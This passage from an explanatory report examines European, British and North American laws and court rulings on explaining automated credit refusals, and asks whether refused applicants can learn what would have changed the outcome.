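Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a full explanation would reveal its trade secrets. Austrian law generally excluded access to information that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot impose such a general rule, and that the applicant's interest in access must be weighed against the company's interest in secrecy in each case.

If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The company may not use secrecy as a reason to tell the applicant nothing.

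This improves on CK's situation, where the agency could in effect judge its own claim to secrecy. But it helps only people who are prepared to bring a complaint or a lawsuit, and they may never see the disputed material.

The procedure also gives companies a reason to offer counterfactuals voluntarily. Arthur Cox suggests that a company with a simple explanation ready may avoid having to hand over its algorithm, and advises companies that assess creditworthiness to be prepared to explain how different data would have changed the result.

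### How much detail have national authorities demanded?

The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute, so the Vienna court had to determine what CK should receive. Other Austrian cases had also been waiting for the judgment, including another complaint about a credit agency, which the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, the federal administrative court, had paused.

Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade body for credit agencies. It said that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that the explanation had to deal with the individual's own case. On counterfactuals, it kept the CJEU's cautious wording, telling agencies that they "could" provide them. It also warned that it could fine companies that failed to give proper explanations.

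A German regional court went further the following month. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the court ruled on a claim by a woman whom several banks had refused small consumer loans. The defendant was SCHUFA, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. The court ordered the agency to list the data behind each score it had sent to the banks and to state what the score would have been without each item. It cited paragraph 62 of the CJEU's judgment. It also awarded the woman €3,000 for the sense of powerlessness she had described.

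The Bayreuth court's reason for choosing this format comes closer to supporting recourse advice than anything else in these rulings. The court thought the information would let people avoid, where possible, actions that count against them, whereas a mathematical formula would be useless to them. It also doubted that competitors could rebuild the agency's system from such answers. SCHUFA had already told the court that it planned to answer future requests in a similar way, and it has since revised its score.

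But a score with one item left out is not quite a counterfactual about the loan, because the woman would learn how much each item had lowered her score but not what score each bank required. The order also leaves open what "without" an item means. In the invented points table, the applicant earned 15 points for credit history. If leaving it out means awarding no points, the total falls from 180 to 165, and the short history seems to have helped. If the lender instead awards the typical 50 points, the total rises to 215, and the history seems to be the whole problem.

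The court did anticipate that removing one of several similar items may change nothing if the others are enough to keep the score down, so the agency has to group such items and give the score without the whole group. This works for two missed payments, but it does not help with items of different kinds, such as a missed payment and a short credit history, when either one alone is enough to lower the score.

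In September 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) applied the CJEU's judgment to the case of a man who had tried to buy electricity and gas. He received a welcome email and then a refusal within a minute. By his account, the credit agency KSV1870 had given him a risk score of 403, and the energy company appeared to refuse anyone at 400 or above. On those figures, he missed the cutoff by a few points, but knowing this would not have told him which of his data to question.

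The agency had listed the factors behind the score and said they could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority called this trivial, since no other effect is possible. It objected that the man could not judge whether his data were correct, or understand how much different data would have changed the result. It ordered the agency to disclose the specific data and statistical principles used, and to explain how each item influenced the score.

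This comes close to requiring counterfactual information. However, the order itself requires disclosure of each item's influence, not of what would have led to approval. The agency could also appeal.

The energy company owed the man an explanation as well, even though the authority accepted that it needed to automate its decisions. The company received at least 6,000 applications a month, and spending half an hour checking each by hand would have taken about 18 full-time employees. The man's objection led the agency to recalculate and improve his score, and the company then offered him a contract on less favourable terms, but he had already signed with a competitor.

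A German appeal court accepted much less detail. In OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the agency had told a man which data it held about him and how it had rated them. For example, it rated his past payment problems as an above-average risk and his use of credit as a well below-average risk. The court thought this was enough for him to look for errors. It relied on the CJEU's statement that people must be able to understand which data a company used, and did not discuss paragraph 62.

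The Nuremberg and Austrian rulings conflict less than they seem to, because KSV1870 had described how its factors could affect anyone, while the man in Nuremberg knew the direction and rough strength of each factor in his own case. This information is more than US law requires, but it would not tell him what change would have been enough.

### Proving that there was an automated decision

Most of the recent German appeal rulings were decided on whether a credit agency had made a solely automated decision about the person, not on the quality of the explanation. People who ask an agency to explain a score have to show this first. Whether the score counts as such a decision depends on how heavily a third party relied on it.

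The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that banks which pay for SCHUFA's scores rely on them, and left it to SCHUFA to prove otherwise. The claimant still had to show that each bank had refused her, which she did by going through the list of enquiries in court. Other regional courts have also ruled against SCHUFA. PayTechLaw reports that one in Bamberg barred it from scoring a claimant solely by automated means and awarded €1,000. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a court in Bremen awarded a man the same amount.

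OLG Nürnberg put the burden of proof on the claimant. It reasoned that banks also look at income and assets, and that the agency knows no more than the applicant about how a bank reaches its decision. The claimant had two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors, which could have led to a refusal whatever his score. The court announced that it intended to dismiss his appeal. OLG Bamberg, another appeal court, took the same view in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), where the claimant only suspected that they had lost a rental contract because of a poor score. It listed similar decisions from courts in Munich and Hamm.

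Austria's highest administrative court has also been strict on this point. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up. The lower court had found that the company could automatically refuse to let customers pay later, but had not found that it refused him. The possibility that a score had influenced a decision was not enough.

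Requiring an actual decision is reasonable, because someone whom nobody has refused has nothing to contest. Requiring the applicant to prove how much weight the score carried is harder to defend. Applicants can seldom find this out, and the CJEU extended Article 22 to credit agencies so that people would not be left without an explanation. The Nuremberg court answered that Article 22 also binds the lender, but as the CJEU had pointed out, the lender usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score. The CJEU may get a chance to clarify the matter, since *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports another request for a ruling on automated credit scoring.

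The applicant with 180 points would not face this problem, because the lender both calculated the score and refused the application. Regulators can act directly against such companies. The Berlin authority in 2023 and the Hamburg authority in 2025 imposed fines over automated refusals of card applications. Both imposed the fines for poor explanations of the refusals, not for failing to tell applicants how to qualify.

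## What do newer European rules and other financial regulators ask for?

The GDPR covers automated decisions of every kind. The EU has since passed a consumer credit directive and the AI Act, which apply more directly to lending. Both give refused applicants a right to an explanation, but neither requires the lender to tell them what would have led to approval. British law doesn't require this either, although official guidance there is more supportive of counterfactuals than the EU laws are.

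### Explanation and review under the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), usually called the second Consumer Credit Directive, requires lenders to assess, before lending, whether a consumer can repay. The assessment must be made in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. Lenders must consider the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use social networks as a source or rely only on the consumer's credit history.

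If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer has a right to human intervention. The directive defines this as a right to:

- get a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision;
- express a point of view to the lender;
- request a review of the assessment and the decision.

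The word "involves" makes this right broader than the GDPR's protection against solely automated decisions. Suppose a loan officer looks at every application whose score falls in a middle band. Under the GDPR, the lender could argue that the officer made the decision. That argument fails under the directive because the score was part of the assessment. The applicant also does not have to prove how much weight the lender gave the score. Several German claimants lost because they could not prove how much weight a bank had given to a credit agency's score.

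The directive's right applies only against the lender, whereas the CJEU ruled that some credit agencies must answer to applicants under the GDPR. The directive leaves it to lenders that buy scores to get the information they need, presumably through their contracts with the agencies. An applicant could use both rights to ask the lender and the agency to explain their parts in the decision.

The European Commission proposed the directive partly to make machine-learning assessments more transparent. The directive's recitals say that the explanation should include the main variables, but neither the recitals nor Article 18 mentions how different data would have changed the decision. The lender would therefore probably have to name card utilisation if the applicant with 180 points asked, since it is one of only four features in the model. It would not have to disclose that paying down the cards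 would have led to approval.

The right to express a point of view may be more useful to this applicant than the explanation. They could tell the reviewer that they have enough savings to pay off the cards, and the reviewer could see from the points table that doing so would bring the total to 205. Article 18 does not oblige the lender to approve the loan, or even to run the new figures. But a reviewer who has the table might still give the applicant the right advice, even with no legal duty to do so.

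### What the refusal itself must include

A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and explain the consumer's right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. If the refusal is based on a credit database, Article 19 also requires the lender to tell the consumer the result of the search, which database it used and what categories of data it took into account.

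None of this amounts to a statement of principal reasons. A European applicant may have to ask what counted against them, as US applicants do when a lender sends only a notice of the right to reasons. So the first letter to the applicant with 180 points need not mention card utilisation.

The lender must also, "where relevant", refer a refused consumer to debt advisory services that are easy to access. This is the only advice the directive requires after a refusal, and it isn't meant to help people qualify. The European Parliament says these services are for consumers who have difficulty meeting their financial commitments. That may not describe the applicant with 180 points, whose main problem is a short credit history. A debt adviser might well suggest paying down the cards, but wouldn't know how much the applicant would have to repay to qualify under this lender's model.

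The difference in approach makes some sense. A refusal can mean that the lender expects the applicant to struggle with repayments, and telling them how to get the loan could harm them. But many applicants are refused for other reasons, and the directive offers them nothing comparable.

### Late national laws

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026. According to Open Banking Tracker's *CCD2 Explained*, 23 of the 27 missed the first deadline, and industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the second by a year.

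Progress varied widely between countries. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France and Slovakia as having fully adopted the rules. Monthio's *CCD2 implementation* reports that Denmark's parliament passed a law to take effect on the November 2026 date. After the first deadline had passed, the law firm A&L Goodbody found that Ireland had not yet published its legislation. Germany's government presented a bill in September 2025, and parliament was still discussing it when JD Supra's *Buy Now, Pay Later* appeared.

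These delays matter because a directive binds governments, not private lenders. If a country is late in passing the directive into law, a refused applicant there generally cannot enforce Article 18 directly against a bank. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot create a right to an explanation that their own law excludes.

The new rules cover more borrowing than the old ones in countries that apply them. In Germany, the consumer credit rules excluded loans below €200 and many interest-free payment deferrals, but the bill would cover most of them. Someone refused a small instalment purchase could then ask for an explanation, just like someone refused a bank loan.

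### "Main elements of the decision" under the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation from the "deployer" (in lending, the lender) of certain high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes. The right applies only when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

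The lender must then explain the AI system's role in the decision and give "the main elements" of that decision. The Act does not define this phrase, but it refers to the decision and not just the system's output, so the explanation should include what people and other rules contributed. If a model scored an applicant above the cut-off but a loan officer refused the application because of an unstable income, explaining the model alone would not be enough.

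The phrase resembles the "principal reasons" in US law and leaves a similar uncertainty about the applicant with 180 points. Utilisation was only 5 points below the typical figure, so a lender could reasonably leave it out as a minor factor. One could also argue that every feature is a main element when there are only four, but even then the lender would have to name utilisation and would not have to give a target. The recital on Article 86 says the explanation should help people exercise their rights, which again suggests that it is meant more for contesting the decision than for improving a later application.

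Article 86 may not apply to this lender, because a points table might not be an AI system. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system appear to exclude some uses of established methods, such as logistic regression. If so, an applicant refused using an XGBoost model would have a right that someone refused using a traditional scorecard lacks, although the two refusals could affect them equally.

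Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. For ordinary consumer loans, the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive already provide most of it. Article 86 is likely to matter more when a person makes the final decision on a loan the directive does not cover, such as a mortgage or a loan to a sole trader.

### When does Article 86 start to apply?

The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify digital law, postponed these rules.

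The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The amended starting dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, include no separate date for Article 86. On the face of the text, the right has therefore applied since August 2026. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte writes more generally in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the August date stands except for the obligations and systems that the amendment postpones. Data Protection Report (2026), another legal publication, dates the duties of high-risk deployers from December 2027 without treating Article 86 separately.

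A refused applicant who relied on the August date would face two difficulties. First, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk yet. Second, if a high-risk system was in use before the postponed rules begin, the amended Act applies to its operators only once the system undergoes "significant changes" in design after that date. The only exception for private lenders is the Act's list of banned practices, which applies to older systems even without such changes.

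Every credit model now in use is an older system in this sense. The exemption covers "this Regulation", not just the postponed sections, so it seems to free these models from Article 86 as well. That wording favours the lender, although an applicant could fairly argue that legislators who intended to delay the right to an explanation would have listed it with the other delayed provisions. Few applicants can therefore count on Article 86 before December 2027, and someone refused by an unchanged model may not be able to use it even then.

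Much will depend on how long a model stays unchanged. A new version with extra features or a different structure could well count as a significant change in design. Refitting the same model to recent loans is harder to classify, and lenders will have an obvious incentive to call it maintenance rather than a significant change.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22 on solely automated decisions. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

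The second change would let a lender rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Automated lending has been legally risky because a bank can nearly always hire someone to read applications, so automation may not count as necessary. The change would settle that argument.

Governments in the Council of the EU, which has to agree the law with the Parliament, were reluctant to change much. Their first compromise text dropped the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. A lobbying letter to the German government, *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), complained that the second text differed little in practice from the current article. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions but stated that the fact that a human could make a decision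 does not rule out automating it. It also said that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

Neither of the Commission's changes to Article 22 would remove the right to an explanation or the right to contest a decision. They might lead to more explanations, because lenders that felt safer automating their decisions would make more of the decisions that trigger these rights. But the applicant with 180 points would gain no new right to be told about card utilisation.

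A less noticed part of the package could have hurt applicants more. People get explanations under the GDPR by requesting access to their data, and the Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests made "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An applicant who asks how a score works in order to qualify for a loan arguably has such a purpose. The May draft replaced this wording with a requirement that the company demonstrate an abusive intention. One of its examples is a person who sends large numbers of near-identical requests only to harm the company. That test would be unlikely to block an ordinary question from a refused borrower.

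The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the two cannot begin before then. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

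### The United Kingdom loosens its rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Companies no longer need consent, a contract or a specific law before they make most solely automated decisions. Similar restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

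A company that uses this freedom must have safeguards for significant decisions, including refusals of credit. It must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act does not define what the information must include, so a lender might try to provide little more than a statement that a computer refused the application.

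UK law still includes the separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which gives applicants a better argument for detail. A British court could consider the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling but does not have to follow it. If the lender with the points table were British, it would probably have to tell an applicant who asked that it had used card utilisation, but it would not have to work out how much lower utilisation would need to be to qualify.

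Ministers could change this without a new Act of Parliament, because they can add to the required safeguards by regulation. That power seems to cover a rule requiring lenders to include a counterfactual in their refusals. This makes the UK one of the easier places to introduce such a duty, at least procedurally.

The most detailed official discussion of counterfactuals is in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. According to the guidance, people who are given the reasons behind a decision can challenge it if they think the reasoning is flawed, or, if they accept the reasoning, consider how to change their behaviour to get a better result next time. The CJEU mentioned only the first use.

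The guidance presents counterfactuals as one of several techniques for explaining complex models, along with SHAP and LIME. It uses loan decisions as an example of where they fit well, because borrowers can change some of the facts that count against them. It also suggests planning for this when building the model, by including some features that people can act on. This is good advice, because a letter can't offer applicants a practical way to qualify if the model uses only facts they can't change. Lenders could easily miss it if they treated explanation as a matter of writing letters.

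The guidance also lists several limits of counterfactuals. A model with many features can have so many counterfactuals that the few a company picks seem arbitrary. Counterfactual methods do not work with every kind of data or model. Counterfactuals also do not show how a model works internally, so they cannot reveal a questionable relationship between its features. The guidance therefore recommends combining them with other explanations.

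The guidance is not binding and predates the 2025 Act. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates consumer lending and has tested explanations on consumers, does not require counterfactuals either.

### What other financial supervisors expect

Most supervisors care first about whether a bank understands its own model. In its *Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring* (2020), the European Banking Authority expects banks that automate credit decisions to understand the model's methods, data, assumptions and limits, and to be able to trace and audit its results. The guidelines neither require nor recommend counterfactuals for refused applicants. A bank could use counterfactuals internally, for instance to check whether a small change in one feature reverses a decision for no good reason.

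Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) include counterfactuals among the common techniques for explaining AI models, but do not propose making them compulsory. Their paper, *Managing Explanations*, was published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They warn that explanation techniques can be inaccurate or unstable, so that similar cases may receive different explanations. They also suggest that regulators could accept models that are hard to explain if banks have other safeguards. That may be reasonable for managing a bank's risks, but a safeguard such as a limit on how much the bank can lend with the model does not help a refused applicant.

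The Monetary Authority of Singapore's principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (2018) come closer to addressing the applicant's concerns. They recommend that financial firms explain, on request, what data they used to make a decision about a person and how the data affected it. Under that standard, a lender should tell the applicant with 180 points that utilisation counted slightly against them, which is more than a US notice has to include. But the principles are voluntary, and a lender can explain how the data affected its decision without explaining how different data would have changed it.

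The Hong Kong Monetary Authority set similar expectations in a 2019 circular to banks on consumer protection and AI. Customers should be able to ask about a decision and request a review, and banks should, where appropriate, explain the types of data and the factors behind the decision. The circular does not require a counterfactual, but a bank could use one to answer a customer's question. For someone who missed the cut-off by 20 points, it would often be the clearest answer.

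## Has any law required advice on how to get a different decision?

A Minnesota law has required such advice since July 2025. If a company uses profiling to make an important decision about someone, that person has a right to learn, where feasible, what they could do to get a different decision. But the law exempts banks and nearly all the data that other lenders hold on applicants. Colorado's law on automated decisions covers most lenders from 1 January 2027, but does not require them to give advice.

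### The Minnesota right

The Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act gives people rights over profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate them or make predictions about them. When profiling contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, a paragraph in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Consumer Personal Data Rights* provides all four things a refused applicant might want.

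- **Reasons:** the company must disclose "the reason that the profiling resulted in the decision".
- **A counterfactual:** if feasible, it must disclose "what actions the consumer might have taken to secure a different decision".
- **Recourse advice:** also if feasible, it must disclose what the person "might take to secure a different decision in the future".
- **Contestation:** the person may "question the result", review the data used, and have wrong data corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

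The counterfactual is narrower than usual because it covers only the person's own actions, but it can still differ from the advice. If the applicant with 180 points had applied for credit less often, they could have scored 40 points for inquiries instead of 30 and needed only 10 more from their cards. They can't undo those applications now, so the advice would be to pay the cards down further.

The law firm Perkins Coie points out in *Minnesota's Unique Spin on Consumer Data Privacy* that this right, unlike the state's right to opt out of profiling, is not limited to automated decisions. A person could therefore use it even if a loan officer made the final decision with the help of a score.

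The wording gives companies wide discretion. An action that "might" secure a different decision need not guarantee one, and the paragraph does not require companies to state an amount, so "Reduce your card balances" could be enough. Companies also need not reveal trade secrets, and might claim that their cut-off scores are trade secrets.

"If feasible" is harder to interpret. It probably refers to whether the company can work out the advice, since a person who has no way to qualify would presumably want to know that. A lender with a points table would then have no excuse for not giving advice, but a lender whose model uses hundreds of features might, because the explanation tools that Blattner and colleagues tested did badly at suggesting realistic changes.

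People have to ask for this information. The company has 45 days to reply, can extend that once by another 45, and must offer an internal appeal if it refuses. People can use the Minnesota Attorney General's template, *MCDPA Template Letter sub g*, to ask what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in future.

### Almost no lenders have to comply

The decisions that the Minnesota right covers include those about financial or lending services, according to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles. But the Act's section on scope, 325M.12, excludes most of those financial and lending decisions.

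The law exempts state and federally chartered banks and credit unions, along with affiliates and subsidiaries that mainly do financial business. It also exempts personal data that companies handle in compliance with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. This second exemption covers nonbank lenders, such as online lenders and finance companies. It includes data about refused applicants, because federal privacy rules treat anyone who applies for personal credit as a consumer.

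A third exemption covers the use of credit information by credit bureaus, their data suppliers and the users of their reports, to the extent that the FCRA regulates that use. A person refused credit because of a bureau's score therefore can't demand advice from the bureau instead.

Business loans fall outside the federal privacy law, but Minnesota's Act still does not cover a sole trader who applies for one, because it protects only people acting in an individual or household context.

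The right may still apply in a few cases. Under the federal rules, a shop does not become a financial institution just by letting customers pay later. If a large retailer scored customers on its own sales records and refused some of them a payment plan, those customers could probably ask what would have led to approval. Someone refused a phone contract in the same way could probably ask too. If the applicant with 180 points lived in Minnesota and had applied to a bank, they would have no right to advice.

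### Connecticut, California and Quebec

Connecticut borrowed from Minnesota's law but did not require advice on how to get a different decision. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 let people question the result of profiling behind an automated decision, learn the reason for that result and review their data. They can have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated only if the decision concerned housing. Connecticut exempts banks, credit unions and data covered by the federal financial privacy law.

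California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which take effect on 1 January 2027, are more detailed. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that people can ask what the system was for, how it processed their information and how the business used the result. The answer covers "the parameters and the specific output". So the lender in the invented case would have to disclose the score of 180, but not what would have raised it to 200.

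Businesses in California must also let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human who can overturn them, with some exceptions. The rules apply only if the system "substantially replaces" human decision-making, so a lender whose staff properly review each score would not have to comply.

California's privacy law contains similar exemptions for financial and credit-report data, so the rules do not cover most consumer lending. They may cover some lending to sole traders, because the state's law also protects people acting in a business capacity and the federal financial privacy law does not apply to business loans. These borrowers would receive an explanation and a way to contest the decision, but no advice on how to get a different one.

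Quebec's privacy law for businesses has no general exemption for lenders. Since September 2023, it has required businesses to tell people when a decision about them is made exclusively by automated means. On request, the business must disclose the information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision". The person can also have wrong information corrected and put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

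The Quebec law again gives applicants reasons and a way to contest the decision. "Parameters" might include the lender's cut-off, which would tell the applicant with 180 points that they had missed it by 20, but they would still have to guess how many points lower card balances would earn. The law applies to provincially regulated lenders, including the large Desjardins group of credit unions, while banks generally come under federal privacy law.

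### Colorado's two attempts

In 2024 Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI. It would have required companies to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human, but not advice on how to get a different decision. The law never took effect. The legislature delayed it from February to June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit challenged it, the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

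Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers any technology that uses computation on personal data to produce a score, prediction or other output that materially influences an important decision. This includes decisions about financial and lending services, and the law has no minimum company size. The lender with the points table would therefore come under it, whereas the EU's AI Act may not cover a traditional scorecard.

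Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the lender must give the person:

- a "plain language description" of the decision and the system's part in it;
- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used;
- an explanation of their rights to correction and human review.

This list does not include the reasons for the decision. The 2024 law required them, but the new one requires a description of the system's role instead. A lender might satisfy the first item by writing "We refused your application, and an automated score decided the result," without identifying anything that counted against the applicant.

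The Act requires that the person reviewing a decision have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", but it does not require the lender to share those factors with the applicant. The reviewer must be able to overturn the decision and may not simply default to the score. Human review is required only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so lenders with thousands of small applications might not have to offer it.

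The right to correct data could help an applicant whose oldest account is missing from their file. It does not extend to the score itself, so the applicant would have to correct the record and then ask for reconsideration. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, expects that banks will have to offer such corrections. A bank might dispute this, because the right works through the state's general privacy law, which exempts financial institutions. For corrections, the new Act overrides three of that law's other exemptions, but not this one.

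### When a federal notice is enough

Colorado lenders already send refusal notices under ECOA and, where a credit report is involved, the FCRA. The Act accepts a federal notice for the same decision if it "also satisfies the notice or disclosure requirements of this section". This condition is nearly circular, but in practice it lets the lender send one letter instead of two. In that letter, the lender can briefly state that it used an automated system and explain how to get more information or exercise the rights to correction and review.

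The attorney general had to write rules filling in the details. The August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore a requirement to give reasons. A disclosure would have to state the specific principal reasons and any score they were based on. It would also have to name any fact that led to automatic denial and any missing information the company needed to make a decision.

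Some of this comes close to a counterfactual. In one of the draft's examples, an organisation refuses someone a grant towards the costs of buying a home because "your income is above the program limit of $75,000", so they know exactly what would have changed the result. In another, the company need only state that a credit score of 580 was an automatic denial factor, so the applicant would not learn whether they needed 581 or 700.

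Most refused borrowers would not have received even this under the August draft, because a lender that had to send a federal notice could skip the whole list. The lender only had to add instructions for getting more information and an explanation of the applicant's rights. The applicant with 180 points would still have received only the two reasons in the federal notice.

The draft would have required lenders to tell some existing borrowers more than they told applicants. In its example, a bank that uses an automated system to send an overdue card debt to collections, and does not send an ECOA notice, would have to give the cardholder the full Colorado disclosure, including any score behind its main reasons. The American Financial Services Association, the trade group for consumer lenders, objected in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) that collecting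 a debt is not a lending service.

The association also saw a problem with combining the notices. Lenders rely on the model form in Regulation B because using it properly protects them from claims that their notice was defective. Adding Colorado's text to the form might forfeit that protection, so the association wanted to attach a separate page instead. A separate page would also work for recourse advice, since it would leave the federal form unchanged.

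### The final rules

In October the department circulated a revised draft. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would have to disclose a person's final score if that person asked for their data. He warned that people could use scores to work out how a model operates. A refused applicant would not learn how to qualify from the score alone.

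The revised draft also made it easier for some lenders to argue that the Act does not apply to a decision. The draft presumed that an automated output had influenced any decision consistent with it, but a company could rebut this presumption by pointing to a hard cut-off that it applied consistently. The lenders' association had asked for minimum credit scores to count as such cut-offs. That would be a strange result for the applicant with 180 points, because the cut-off of 200 affected them only when the lender compared it with an automated score.

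A comment filed that month by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, suggests that the revised draft still required little detail. Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each decision, according to Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. In Thornhill's example, a job applicant learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience but required twelve. An explanation like that would be both a reason and a counterfactual.

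By early December the department had adopted the rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so the lenders' objection failed. The rules also set out when companies can decline a request for human review.

The adopted rules are unlikely to require lenders to state what would have changed the outcome. Neither the Act nor the August draft contains such a duty. The lenders' association had already argued that parts of the August draft went beyond the attorney general's power to clarify and implement the Act, and that objection would have been much stronger against a duty of this kind. The August draft did allow companies to volunteer extra information, such as the range of possible scores.

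Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if he thinks it can be fixed. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of an employee.

### Advice for almost everyone except borrowers

| Law | What a person can get | Kind of right | Lending covered |
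|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | The reason, past and future actions that might change the decision, correction and re-evaluation | Reasons, counterfactual, recourse advice, contestation | Almost none |
| Connecticut | The reason, a chance to question it and a review of the data | Reasons, contestation | Almost none |
| California | How the system used their data, its output, and an opt-out or human appeal | Reasons, contestation | Little, perhaps some loans to sole traders |
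| Quebec | The reasons, principal factors and parameters, correction and a chance to respond | Reasons, contestation | Most lenders other than banks |
| Colorado | The system's role, reasons through the federal notice, correction and human review | Reasons, contestation | Most consumer lending |

Exemptions for financial data are a standard part of state privacy laws, so Minnesota's do not show that its legislators considered advice for borrowers and rejected it. The law's author explained in the Minnesota Attorney General's *New Minnesota law creates stronger privacy protections for residents* (2025) that eighteen state privacy laws share a framework that originated in Washington state. He added the right to question profiling to this framework. The usual argument for the exemptions is that federal law already regulates the financial industry. That argument is reasonable for data privacy,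 but the federal financial privacy law does not require lenders to explain refusals to applicants, and ECOA does not require lenders to advise them.

Colorado's experience suggests that a state would meet strong resistance if it directly required lenders to tell refused applicants how to get a different decision. Lenders there were contesting much smaller demands, such as how to describe the automated system's role. The American Financial Services Association thought it would be enough to say that the lender had used the system "to generate electronic scoring metrics and evaluate your credit application".

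## When does recourse advice mislead or harm?

"Pay down your cards and apply again" is good advice for the applicant with 180 points only if they act as the lender's calculation assumes and the lender's model stays the same until they reapply. Otherwise they could spend their savings and still be refused. Another problem is that advice can help people get loans without making them any more likely to repay.

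### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind both counterfactual explanations and principal reasons. The first three are that a change in a feature corresponds to a real action, that the lender's data show which changes are comparable, and that these changes affect nothing else in the person's life. The fourth is that the model stays the same over time, that increasing a feature always moves the result in the same direction, and that the only possible results are yes and no.

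Suppose the applicant owes $3,000 on each of two cards with $5,000 limits, a utilisation of 60 percent. Paying off $3,000 would lower utilisation to 30 percent and raise the score to 205. But the applicant might pay off one card and then close it, because that seems responsible. The remaining $3,000 would then be 60 percent of the remaining limit, so the payment would not raise the score.

Applicants can also follow the advice and still be refused because something the letter never mentioned has changed. Income earns this applicant 90 of their 180 points, so the lender has no obvious reason to mention it in a letter about card balances. If they pay down the cards but also move to a lower-paid job that reduces their income score by 10, they will have 195 points and be refused again. An explanation may therefore have to tell people what not to change, which makes the letter longer.

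Comparing the effort that different changes require is harder still. One lender might calculate from its data that an extra year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another might calculate $10,000, so the two could advise the same person differently. Neither figure measures effort, which depends on the applicant's circumstances. Someone with spare cash can give up $3,000 more easily than someone who needs it for the next two months' rent.

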